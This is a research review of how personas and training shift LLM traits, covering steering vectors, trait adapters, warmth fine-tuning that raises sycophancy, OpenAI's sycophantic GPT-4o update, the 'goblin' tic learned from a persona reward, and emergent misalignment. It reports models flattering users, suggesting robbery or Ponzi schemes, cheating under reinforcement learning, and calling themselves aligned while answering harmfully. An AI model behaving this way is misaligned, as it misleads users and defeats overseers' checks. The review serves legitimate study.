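Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found nearly orthogonal directions for the Big Five traits in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a 50-item Big Five test as each of 406 fictional characters. They then put the characters' explanations of their answers into prompts and recorded the model's activations as it responded to ten ordinary requests. For each trait, they used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the characters' scores. The directions also separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, so they weren't specific to the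 questionnaire.

The directions were much less useful for steering traits than for predicting them. Adding the extraversion direction changed which statements the model chose to describe itself, but the effect vanished when the prompt contained a character description, and answers to open-ended questions barely changed. The published results also don't show whether steering changed the other four traits.

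Directions that steer behaviour can overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found correlations between several of them, including those for agreeableness and openness. Forcing all the directions to be orthogonal reduced the overlap but made steering much weaker.

Some loss is to be expected from the geometry. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of c (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), removing the shared part from one of them leaves this fraction of its length:

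√(1 − c²)

With a similarity of 0.6, 80% of the length remains, but with 0.9, only 44% does. A developer can stretch the remainder back to the original length, but this won't restore the effect if the shared part produced most of it.

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) compared ordinary, partly orthogonal and fully orthogonal directions in two models with about 8 billion parameters. They concluded that the traits are slightly coupled, and that this limits how independently each can be controlled.

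Other teams are more optimistic. *PERSONA* (2026) adds and subtracts vectors that it describes as orthogonal, although Blas and colleagues don't count it among the studies that others can currently replicate. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains the vectors one after another, so that each accounts for the shift caused by earlier ones. It reports much less interference between traits, but the method still needs testing on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

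Two traits can still affect each other when their vectors have low similarity, because the layers after the steered one can combine directions in new ways and each word the model writes influences the next. Some steering studies haven't measured these effects. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), for example, adjusted one trait at a time and left measuring the expected changes in other traits to future work.

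### Adapters trained to move one trait

*Persona Cartography* (July 2026) tried to prevent spillover during training. It used *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that a developer can add to a model and scale up or down. Each trait had one adapter to raise it and one to lower it. Another model wrote the training examples from a description of the target trait that included an instruction not to vary the other four.

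In tests of six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, scaling up a trait's adapter mostly moved that trait steadily in one direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, which had the fullest tests, each of the ten adapters changed its own trait more than any other, but the other traits still moved.

The model that wrote the examples may have linked the traits despite the instruction. If so, the adapters would have learned the link from those examples. The training process also had effects of its own. A control adapter, trained not to vary on any of the five traits, changed how often the model wrongly apologised when a user disputed a correct answer, by almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did.

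Spillover also occurred with traits found in the model's own behaviour, which may be better ones to separate than human traits. The team looked for patterns in 2,500 conversations with Llama 3.1 8B and found four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (care about what it claims to know). They then trained adapters to raise and lower initiative, and epistemic caution fell in both cases. λ can miss this kind of side effect because the upward and downward correlations have opposite signs.

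### Cancelling side effects

If a developer can't isolate a trait, they may be able to cancel its side effects with a second adjustment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unit of an agreeableness adapter raises agreeableness by 1 point and conscientiousness by 0.3. One unit of a conscientiousness adapter raises conscientiousness by 1 point and agreeableness by 0.2. To raise agreeableness by 1 point and leave conscientiousness unchanged, the developer needs strengths *a* and *c* that satisfy:

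agreeableness: *a* + 0.2*c* = 1

conscientiousness: 0.3*a* + *c* = 0

The solution is *a* = 1.06 and *c* = −0.32, so the developer uses slightly more of the agreeableness adapter and a small negative amount of the other adapter. This calculation requires slopes, so it can't be done with a matrix of correlations.

The effects of the adapters in *Persona Cartography* roughly added up. When the paper combined an adapter that lowered conscientiousness with one that raised extraversion, each of those two traits changed by about as much as it had with its own adapter alone. The combined effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

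Raising agreeableness made Llama 3.1 8B comply less often with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The team reduced this side effect by adding an adapter for high conscientiousness, which kept the protection against jailbreaks with little increase in unnecessary refusals.

Developers can probably remove some spillover, but only the part they have measured. An adjustment that cancels a change in conscientiousness may alter something nobody tested, such as how the model treats a distressed user. Cancelling also works best when side effects grow in proportion to the push, and in Blas's experiments only 56% of the off-target trends met even the loosest standard for being linear. Strong combinations of adapters can also damage general ability. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a knowledge test tended to fall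 as the total strength of its adapters rose.

Some side effects also can't be removed without changing the trait. *Persona Cartography* defines agreeableness to include trust, compliance and concern for others, so an adapter that held all three fixed could raise agreeableness only slightly.

A developer who can only write prompts can add a second instruction to offset the first, but can't set its strength precisely. In experiments by Fitz's team, the effects of combined personas didn't add up predictably, so the developer would have to test the complete prompt again after every change.

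## When a tone is trained in: warm models and OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality

Training a tone into a model's weights can also have side effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that models trained to sound warmer also made more mistakes. Nature published a revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in April 2026. It added a third model to one of the main controls.

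### Warmer wording, same facts

The team took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend". It instructed GPT-4o to use empathy, reassurance, informal language and the word "we", while preserving all factual details and adding very little length. The team then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o itself.

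The warm replies were supposed to contain the same facts as the originals, so any loss of accuracy would be spillover. The team checked whether the facts matched by comparing only 50 rewritten replies with the originals. If the rewriting had dropped a correction from 2% of the replies, a sample of 50 would include none of the affected replies more than a third of the time.

The test questions covered general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. For example, when asked whether shop-bought vegetarian foods commonly contain hidden meat, the warm Llama 70B replied that it was so glad to get the question and that many of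 them can.

The team also added personal remarks to the same questions, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer ("I think the answer is London"). The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
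| An emotion (average of three) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Among single remarks, those expressing sadness had the largest effect, while those expressing anger or happiness made no significant difference. The range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract is well above most of these averages and presumably describes particular models and tests.

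The 11-point increase in errors when users expressed false beliefs overstates the rise in sycophancy. Warm models made about 7 more errors per 100 questions even when the user expressed no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to go along with the user.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school maths, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

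### Cold models and bluntness

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the examples. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o produce a cold version of the same conversations, with instructions to keep replies concise and direct and to remove reassurance, encouragement, exclamation marks and the word "we". They trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the cold replies, and the resulting error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

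The warm and cold training weren't perfectly matched. The cold instructions asked for concise, well-organised information as well as less warmth. GPT-4o's cold training was also less stable, so the team used a lower learning rate, and the cold GPT-4o may have changed less than the warm one for that reason alone.

The cold style is the closest thing in these experiments to a trained blunt tone, and its results suggest that training a model to be direct needn't make it less accurate and may even help. But the cold instructions only removed warmth. They didn't tell the model to criticise people or to stop caring about offending them, as the Grok instruction did. The tests also measured only accuracy, so they can't show whether a cold model treats a distressed user badly. That is a realistic worry, since in *FIGS* (2026) a prompt to prioritise accuracy made all eight current models respond too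 coldly more often. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

The team also tested warmth without training by giving the same three models a system prompt with much the same warmth instructions. Errors also rose, by up to 14 points in Qwen 32B when users stated false beliefs, but the effects were smaller and less consistent than after training. Another team later gave this prompt to two other models and got opposite results on school maths. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 84.6%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the long prompt helped a weaker model organise its answers.

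### Training on the original replies

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, by that second team (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), disputes that warmth causes the errors. They point out that the warmth study had no model trained on the original, unrewritten replies. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on three versions of it. One version kept the original replies, one made them all warm, and one varied the tone by subject, such as direct for maths and warm for emotional support.

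Three of their tests use the same question sets as the warmth study: general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine. Averaged over these three, accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

| | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |
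| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 | −5.8 |

Training on these conversations lowered scores by about 6 points regardless of tone. A researcher who had tested only the warm versions would have attributed the whole drop to warmth.

This seems to contradict the cold control, in which training on the same kind of conversations did little harm. Model size may explain the difference, because the cold models were much larger, and in the warmth study too, only the smallest model lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, and their general-knowledge test required an exact match, which a chatty but correct answer can fail. Neither team trained the same model on warm, cold and original replies, which would be the obvious test. The cold control is still good evidence that tone affects accuracy in larger models, but comparing warm models with cold ones may exaggerate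 the harm from warmth, because cold training sometimes improved on the original model.

Shi's own data also contain a sign that warmth matters. Warm training on a second, smaller training set, whose subjects matched the tests, lowered average accuracy on the three tests by only 0.6 points. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the warm models' honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. In all six comparisons across both training sets, the models with a varied tone scored higher on this test than the warm ones, by 16 points on average. The varied set included firm corrections of users' mistakes, so it may have taught the models different content as well as a different tone. Even so, the pattern suggests that warmth has less effect on what a model knows than on whether it contradicts that knowledge under pressure.

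The finding about sad users still needs a direct replication. Shi's team added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to their questions, using Llama and DeepSeek models trained on the smaller set. On general knowledge, the remarks lowered accuracy by 5 points in the warm Llama and 4 in the original, and by 1 point in the warm DeepSeek and 4 in the original. These results don't suggest that warm models are more sensitive to emotion than the originals, but they average four emotions, and only sadness had a clear effect in the warmth study.

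### Opinions that come with a voice

Training on a narrow subject can also shift a model's opinions on other subjects. Researchers already knew that training on harmful material such as insecure code can make a model behave badly in general, which they call emergent misalignment. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) tested whether harmless-looking material could do something similar by training GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers about economics, music, workplace policy or food safety.

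Like the warmth study, one of their experiments changed the tone and kept the facts. The team wrote accurate answers to 100 food safety questions, then rewrote them in the voice of "a polished wellness publication", with talk of purity and contamination. A judge model scored how credulous each model was on health questions. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.10, the model trained on the plain answers 0.04, the one trained on the wellness version 0.59, and a third model, trained on false answers, 0.98. The wellness model also pushed back less against dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58 compared with the original's 0.74.

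Some of the rise in credulity probably comes from the scoring. The wellness model's score also rose by 0.27 on 46 control questions, where a change in beliefs shouldn't affect it. The judge's scores may have reflected the model's tone as well as its claims.

The political experiments had cleaner controls. The team answered the same 200 economics questions from a right-leaning or left-leaning viewpoint, in dry academic prose. The models trained on these answers moved in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday tastes, but barely changed on the control questions. When asked open questions, such as what it thinks of a particular group of people, the right-leaning economics model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, compared with 51% for a model trained on the musical tastes of a conservative country fan and 0% for the original model.

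Training GPT-4.1 on 50 workplace-policy answers written in the style of an HR consultant moved it about 90% as far to the left as training on the left-leaning economics answers did. Models trained on "balanced" economics answers ended up to the right of the original, so a developer can't assume that neutral-looking data will leave a model's opinions unchanged.

The shifts here also depended on voice. They became smaller when Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics and music answers in a chatbot's usual style while keeping the content the same. A distinctive voice may lead the model to imitate a particular kind of person, including that person's opinions on other subjects. The team saw some evidence of this in a model that became right-wing on some subjects and left-wing on others after training on a snobbish professor's answers about classical music.

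To test how well a prompt predicts these side effects, the team put five of the training examples in the original model's system prompt. This reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of the shift on other subjects, so a prompt can show the likely direction of a side effect while badly underestimating its size. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary assistant data into the training data only partly removed the shift. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning one remained significantly shifted on two of ten subjects.

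The shifts were smaller in Gemma 3 12B, the only other model tested. On an independent survey of political opinions, the partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Still, the findings make it more plausible that new training data could have changed Grok's politics in July 2025, as Read suggested, even if none of the data were openly hateful.

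### Rewards that taught something extra

In the experiments above, researchers chose the replies that the models imitated. Companies also use reinforcement learning, which gives them less control over style because a model can pick up any habit that happens to earn a high score.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. Most of the other tests looked good, and the users who tried the update early seemed to like it.

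After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't consider this alarming at the time, but the words became more common with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published parts of the prompt don't mention goblins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses therefore contained 33.3% of the mentions, which gives this ratio:

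rate under Nerdy / rate elsewhere = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, responses from the Nerdy personality contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. Some of the difference could be due to who chose the personality, since people who like a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

An audit of the training rewards gave better evidence, because it compared replies to the same task. OpenAI had trained its models to play the Nerdy personality well by rewarding replies in the right style. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher on this reward than replies without them. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher, and the replies with these words may also have been more playful in other ways.

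### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to replies written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies with and without that prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from replies with the prompt to replies without it.

"The same proportion" is compatible with very different amounts. These invented rates keep the ratio of 78 to 1:

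| Goblin mentions per million replies | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy prompt | 78 | 156 |
| No persona | 1 | 2 |

Both rates double, but the Nerdy rate rises by 78 and the other by only 1. Because so few responses use Nerdy, a third of all the extra goblins would still appear in ordinary conversations at OpenAI's proportions.

The example also shows that a spillover table can leave out effects of training. Subtracting the control score from the persona score gives 77 before training and 154 after, so the Nerdy prompt seems to have become stronger, but the difference doesn't show that the control score also changed. A developer can detect that change only by running the control prompt on the earlier model as well.

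The habit could also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often in the replies it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on them becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

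The evidence for the fourth step is fairly direct. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The company hasn't reported the result of training a model without those examples, so outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-5.5's habit of using these words came from them.

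OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to a prompt that, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, twice instructed GPT-5.5 never to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant.

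### When a habit stays with its prompt

The goblin case inspired an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to use the word "Goblin" under one system prompt, then counted how often the models used it under others. They repeated this with 15 training prompts and three other habits, including sycophancy.

How far a habit spread depended on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of its replies under that prompt and 39% under the others. For Llama, the figures were 60% and 51%. Habits trained under more distinctive characters tended to spread less. With a prompt describing a playful mentor, the rate was 62 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others.

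The team explains this by how closely the training prompt resembles the model's default character, which they measured from the models' activations before training. Habits trained under prompts further from the default tended to stay more confined to those prompts, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

The small-model result is consistent with OpenAI's account of Nerdy, which was also a playful mentor, because most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins occurred in conversations that used Nerdy. The leak was noticeable mainly because ChatGPT has so many other conversations.

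Earlier training may also have made the leak worse. Zhao and colleagues found that a habit spreads more widely if the model has already been trained without a system prompt, even on a different habit. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and the others fell from 20.7 points to 7.4 when the model had first been trained to mention goblins. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a new persona habit may be harder to confine in them than in a fresh experiment.

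The same paper describes a way to keep a habit trained under one prompt from spreading to others. During training, the developer also penalises the model for changing the answers it originally gave without a system prompt. With this penalty, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5% in Qwen and from 51% to 6% in Llama, while mentions under the training prompt didn't fall. The method still needs testing on personas trained by reinforcement learning, as Nerdy was. In a coding experiment that used reinforcement learning, the penalty almost eliminated cheating under every prompt, including the one used in training. A similar effect on a persona could remove the playfulness the developer wanted.

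### Deleting an instruction and removing a habit

When a developer deletes a persona instruction, as xAI did with Grok's, the instruction no longer directly affects new conversations. To remove a trained tone, the developer has to retrain the model or go back to an older one. With GPT-4o, OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, then began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

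A new instruction can hold back a trained habit, but it may not remove it completely. Zhao's team trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and without a system prompt it accepted all of them. A prompt telling it to refuse such requests lowered the rate to 26%. Before this training, the model accepted none, with or without that prompt. The Codex instruction about goblins also holds back a trained habit, which returns when the instruction is removed. OpenAI published a command to remove it.

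The distinction between instructions and training becomes less clear over several generations of models. If a company trains its next model on replies that the current one wrote under a persona, the persona's side effects can outlast the instruction that caused them. The company can filter those replies, as OpenAI did, but filtering works best for habits that a word search can find, such as mentioning goblins. No keyword identifies a tendency to agree with sad users, and the company would have to know about that tendency before it could look for it.

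## Why traits move together inside the model

Graham's experiments suggested that a model given a distinctive voice can take on a whole character. The leading explanation is that language models learn which traits occur together in the people and fictional characters they encounter in text. On this account, a narrow cue, such as an instruction to be blunt, leads the model to infer a character that fits it, along with that character's other traits.

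### Inferring a character from a cue

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this explanation in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*, crediting earlier writers with the idea. A model first learns to predict text. To predict what a character in a story will say next, it has to represent that character's beliefs, aims and temperament. Later training refines one of these characters, the assistant who answers users, and each new training example is evidence about what the assistant is like. For example, a model trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the 19th century. The team reasons that "a person who does one is more likely to do the other".

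A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could produce spillover. Suppose the assistant could turn out to be any of three characters:

| Character | Probability before the cue | Chance that text describes them as blunt | Probability after the cue | Replies that insult someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate helper | 90% | 5% | 41% | 0% |
| Frank expert | 8% | 60% | 43% | 2% |
| Troll | 2% | 90% | 16% | 50% |

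The fourth column is the second multiplied by the third and divided by the total, following Bayes' rule. The cue contains nothing about insults, but the expected share of insulting replies rises from 1.2% to 9%, nearly all of it from the troll. If text almost never describes trolls as "blunt but kind", adding "but kind" to the cue would remove most of the increase.

Models trained to write insecure code can become malicious in general, but not if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. Researchers call this use of explicit requests *inoculation prompting*. Marks and colleagues argue that writing insecure code is a sign of malice when nobody asked for it, but of obedience when the model was told to write it.

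### Other explanations

A model may simply be following its instructions, as it probably was when Fitz's "extremely unsure" character gave in to users.

The model may also be copying the tone of its context. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* points out that this context includes the model's own earlier replies, so one sycophantic answer makes another more likely. The article suggests that this effect pulled @grok further into its "MechaHitler" character, and notes that the chatbot on xAI's website didn't change the same way. But xAI blamed instructions in @grok's own prompt, which could explain that difference equally well.

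A third possibility is that an instruction to be offensive makes the model less likely to refuse requests, without giving it a nastier character. The model would then write more harmful content, but only when asked.

The explanations differ in what they predict for a model told to be blunt:

| Explanation | Ordinary question | Hostile thread | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character inference | May be contemptuous or careless | May be hostile | May comply |
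| Instruction-following | Blunt | Blunt | Refuses bluntly |
| Copying the context | Blunt | Hostile | Refuses bluntly |
| Weakened refusal | Blunt | Hostile if asked | Complies |

All four explanations could be partly true. Side effects in ordinary conversations are the best evidence for character inference, because the other three don't predict them.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find a character trait inside a model. Researchers who use the method follow roughly these steps:

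1. A language model writes opposing system prompts, such as one for an evil character and one for a harmless character, and questions that give the character a chance to show the trait.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. A judge model discards replies that don't fit their prompt.
3. The researchers average the activations over all the replies of each kind, and subtract the average without the trait from the average with it, much as Blas's team did with first-person statements.

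To read the trait from new activations, they calculate how far those activations point along the vector:

reading = (activations · vector) / length of the vector

Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so activations of (2, 1) give a reading of (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.

Anthropic's team tested vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and combined them with various questions. The vector's activation before the reply began predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. Adding the vector to the models' activations also caused the models to show the trait.

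This is good evidence that a system prompt changes a model's internal state before it writes a word. It's weaker evidence for character inference, because each prompt asked for the same trait the team measured, and a model that only followed instructions would produce the same result. A stronger test would check whether the "evil" reading rises when a prompt asks only for bluntness or humour. Anthropic did find several traits moving together, but after training rather than prompting. Models trained on wrong answers to maths problems became more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up.

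The vectors seem to come from ordinary text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous characters at 17 points in the early training of OLMo-3 7B, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of that training, long before the model learned to be an assistant. These early vectors still steered the finished assistant, although their similarity to the final ones was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction). Humour took much longer to develop than evil. The results fit the first half of the explanation, that models learn traits from text, but they don't show that models learn which traits go together.

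### Emergent misalignment and the "toxic persona"

The best evidence that traits move together is emergent misalignment, in which harmful training in a narrow area can make a model behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with incorrect answers from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers didn't become misaligned.

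The team looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into many *features*, each with its own direction. Using questions that tend to reveal misalignment, they compared the features' activations before and after training. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activation had risen most and steered the model with each one. Ten had especially strong effects, increasing misalignment in the original model and reducing it in the misaligned ones.

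The strongest of the ten features, which the team calls the "toxic persona" feature, activates most in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the team's behavioural test detected no misalignment.

Two of the rival explanations, that the model is following or copying its context and that its refusals have weakened, don't fit these results well. The test conversations contained no instruction to be evil and no hostile thread to copy. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became broadly misaligned only after training on bad advice, and to about the same degree as the ordinary version.

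Misalignment also emerged when the team trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning, where the only feedback was a score that favoured incorrect answers. The earlier training had used bad answers that another model wrote under instructions to be wrong, and those answers might themselves have taught a malicious character. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

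### The link to sarcasm

Several of the ten features concern sarcasm, which is much closer to the tones developers ask for than evil is. In a large collection of real chats, three of them activate most strongly on instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant. One represents satirical bad advice. A model may connect "be sarcastic" with harmful advice because so much sarcastic writing recommends the opposite of what its author means.

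Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found a similar pattern in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, August 2026). They trained each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a model trained on good advice in the same field. The harmful training made 17–35% of replies to open questions misaligned. It also amplified features for sarcasm, jailbreaks, manipulation and roleplay, and suppressed features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

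The team then took the models trained on good advice and steered them with 126 hand-picked features. About a fifth of these features, including some related to sarcasm, caused misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

The link to sarcasm should be treated with caution, because most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment, and the researchers gave priority to ones whose descriptions mentioned sarcasm, harm or deception. They also tested the opposite direction from a persona instruction. They found that training on harmful advice made sarcasm features more active, but they didn't train or prompt a model to be sarcastic and then look for harm. Side effects can be much stronger in one direction than in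 the other, as Hunter's team found with honesty and narcissism.

Weakened refusal may also explain part of the results. Strengthening one of the suppressed features, which represents claims about the assistant's role, cut misalignment in a Llama model from 23% to 2%. Misalignment may therefore come as much from losing the assistant's usual character as from gaining a bad one.

Vetter and colleagues collected human-written web documents that strongly activated the harmful features, many of them about villains and domination. Training on them produced little misalignment and a lot of incoherent text. The researchers then had a model turn the same material into questions and answers. After training on these, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned replies 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on questions and answers based on random documents. They suggest that the questions and answers attach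 an existing character to the assistant role. If so, a system prompt that begins "You are" might do the same, but the study didn't test prompts.

### Misaligned models that call themselves aligned

If training on harmful data gave a model one coherent evil character, the model should also describe itself as evil. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, April 2026) tested this by training Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. The researchers showed each trained model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which one it resembled.

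Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, chose the aligned description every time. Yet when the team asked each question ten times, these three models gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions. The insecure-code model also failed to recognise its own worst replies, picking them only 14% of the time when asked to choose between one of them and an alternative.

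The difference may have more to do with how the data were written than with their subjects. The financial, medical and sports datasets came from one earlier paper, and the other three came from two other papers. The models that called themselves aligned weren't completely consistent, since they rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above the original model's 0.04.

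Character inference can explain these models, since a deceptive character would also claim to be aligned. But it fits either answer, so it doesn't predict which one a model will give. The finding also shows the risk of relying on questionnaires, which would have missed much of the problem in half of the models.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) go further in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* and reject the idea of a general evil character. They used the model's activations before training to measure how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the harmful training data. The trained model's replies became less evil as the prompts became less similar to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was calculated on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so it is probably weaker for single prompts. Rewriting the same training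 content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half.

A direction that represents misalignment in one model may represent something different in another. Li's team took such a direction from an Olmo model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice instead. The medical model's misalignment rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing that model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

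These results are evidence against a single evil character that appears everywhere, but not against character inference in general, because a model could learn a character that it uses mostly in situations like those it was trained on. Zhao and Wu's team found a similar pattern in verbal habits, which often appeared mainly with prompts similar to the one used in training.

### Playing a character without believing it

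A persona may change what a model says more than it changes what the model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five typical characters from the past. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true or false. They applied it to false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether".

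Under a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B always identified itself as the character, but the probe showed little change in what the model represented as true. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers also had little effect. On a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, the character's false beliefs moved up by only 0.05. When challenged on one of these beliefs, the fine-tuned model defended it 14% of the time, and it often backed down while staying in character.

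Emergent misalignment changed the model more deeply. Probe scores for false claims about historical evil, such as denials of atrocities, rose by 0.28, and the misaligned model defended 56% of false claims overall. The gap in probe scores is somewhat exaggerated because claims about historical evil moved most, while neutral claims barely moved. A more intensive form of character training changed the probe scores less than emergent misalignment, but those models defended the character's beliefs 62% of the time. So fine-tuning doesn't always produce a deeper change than a prompt, and much depends on the data and method.

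The team acknowledges that the probe may measure how plausible a statement sounds. And because the experiment concerns factual beliefs, it doesn't show whether a persona changes how the model represents kindness or hostility. An insult also does the same harm whether or not the model represents it as part of an act.

*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how deeply a model adopts a persona and how much the persona changes its behaviour. The test has 30 items. Some check whether the model keeps claiming to be the character under pressure, and these give a depth score. Others, mostly about refusals and moral judgement, give a score for *value drift*, which here means a shift towards harmful behaviour.

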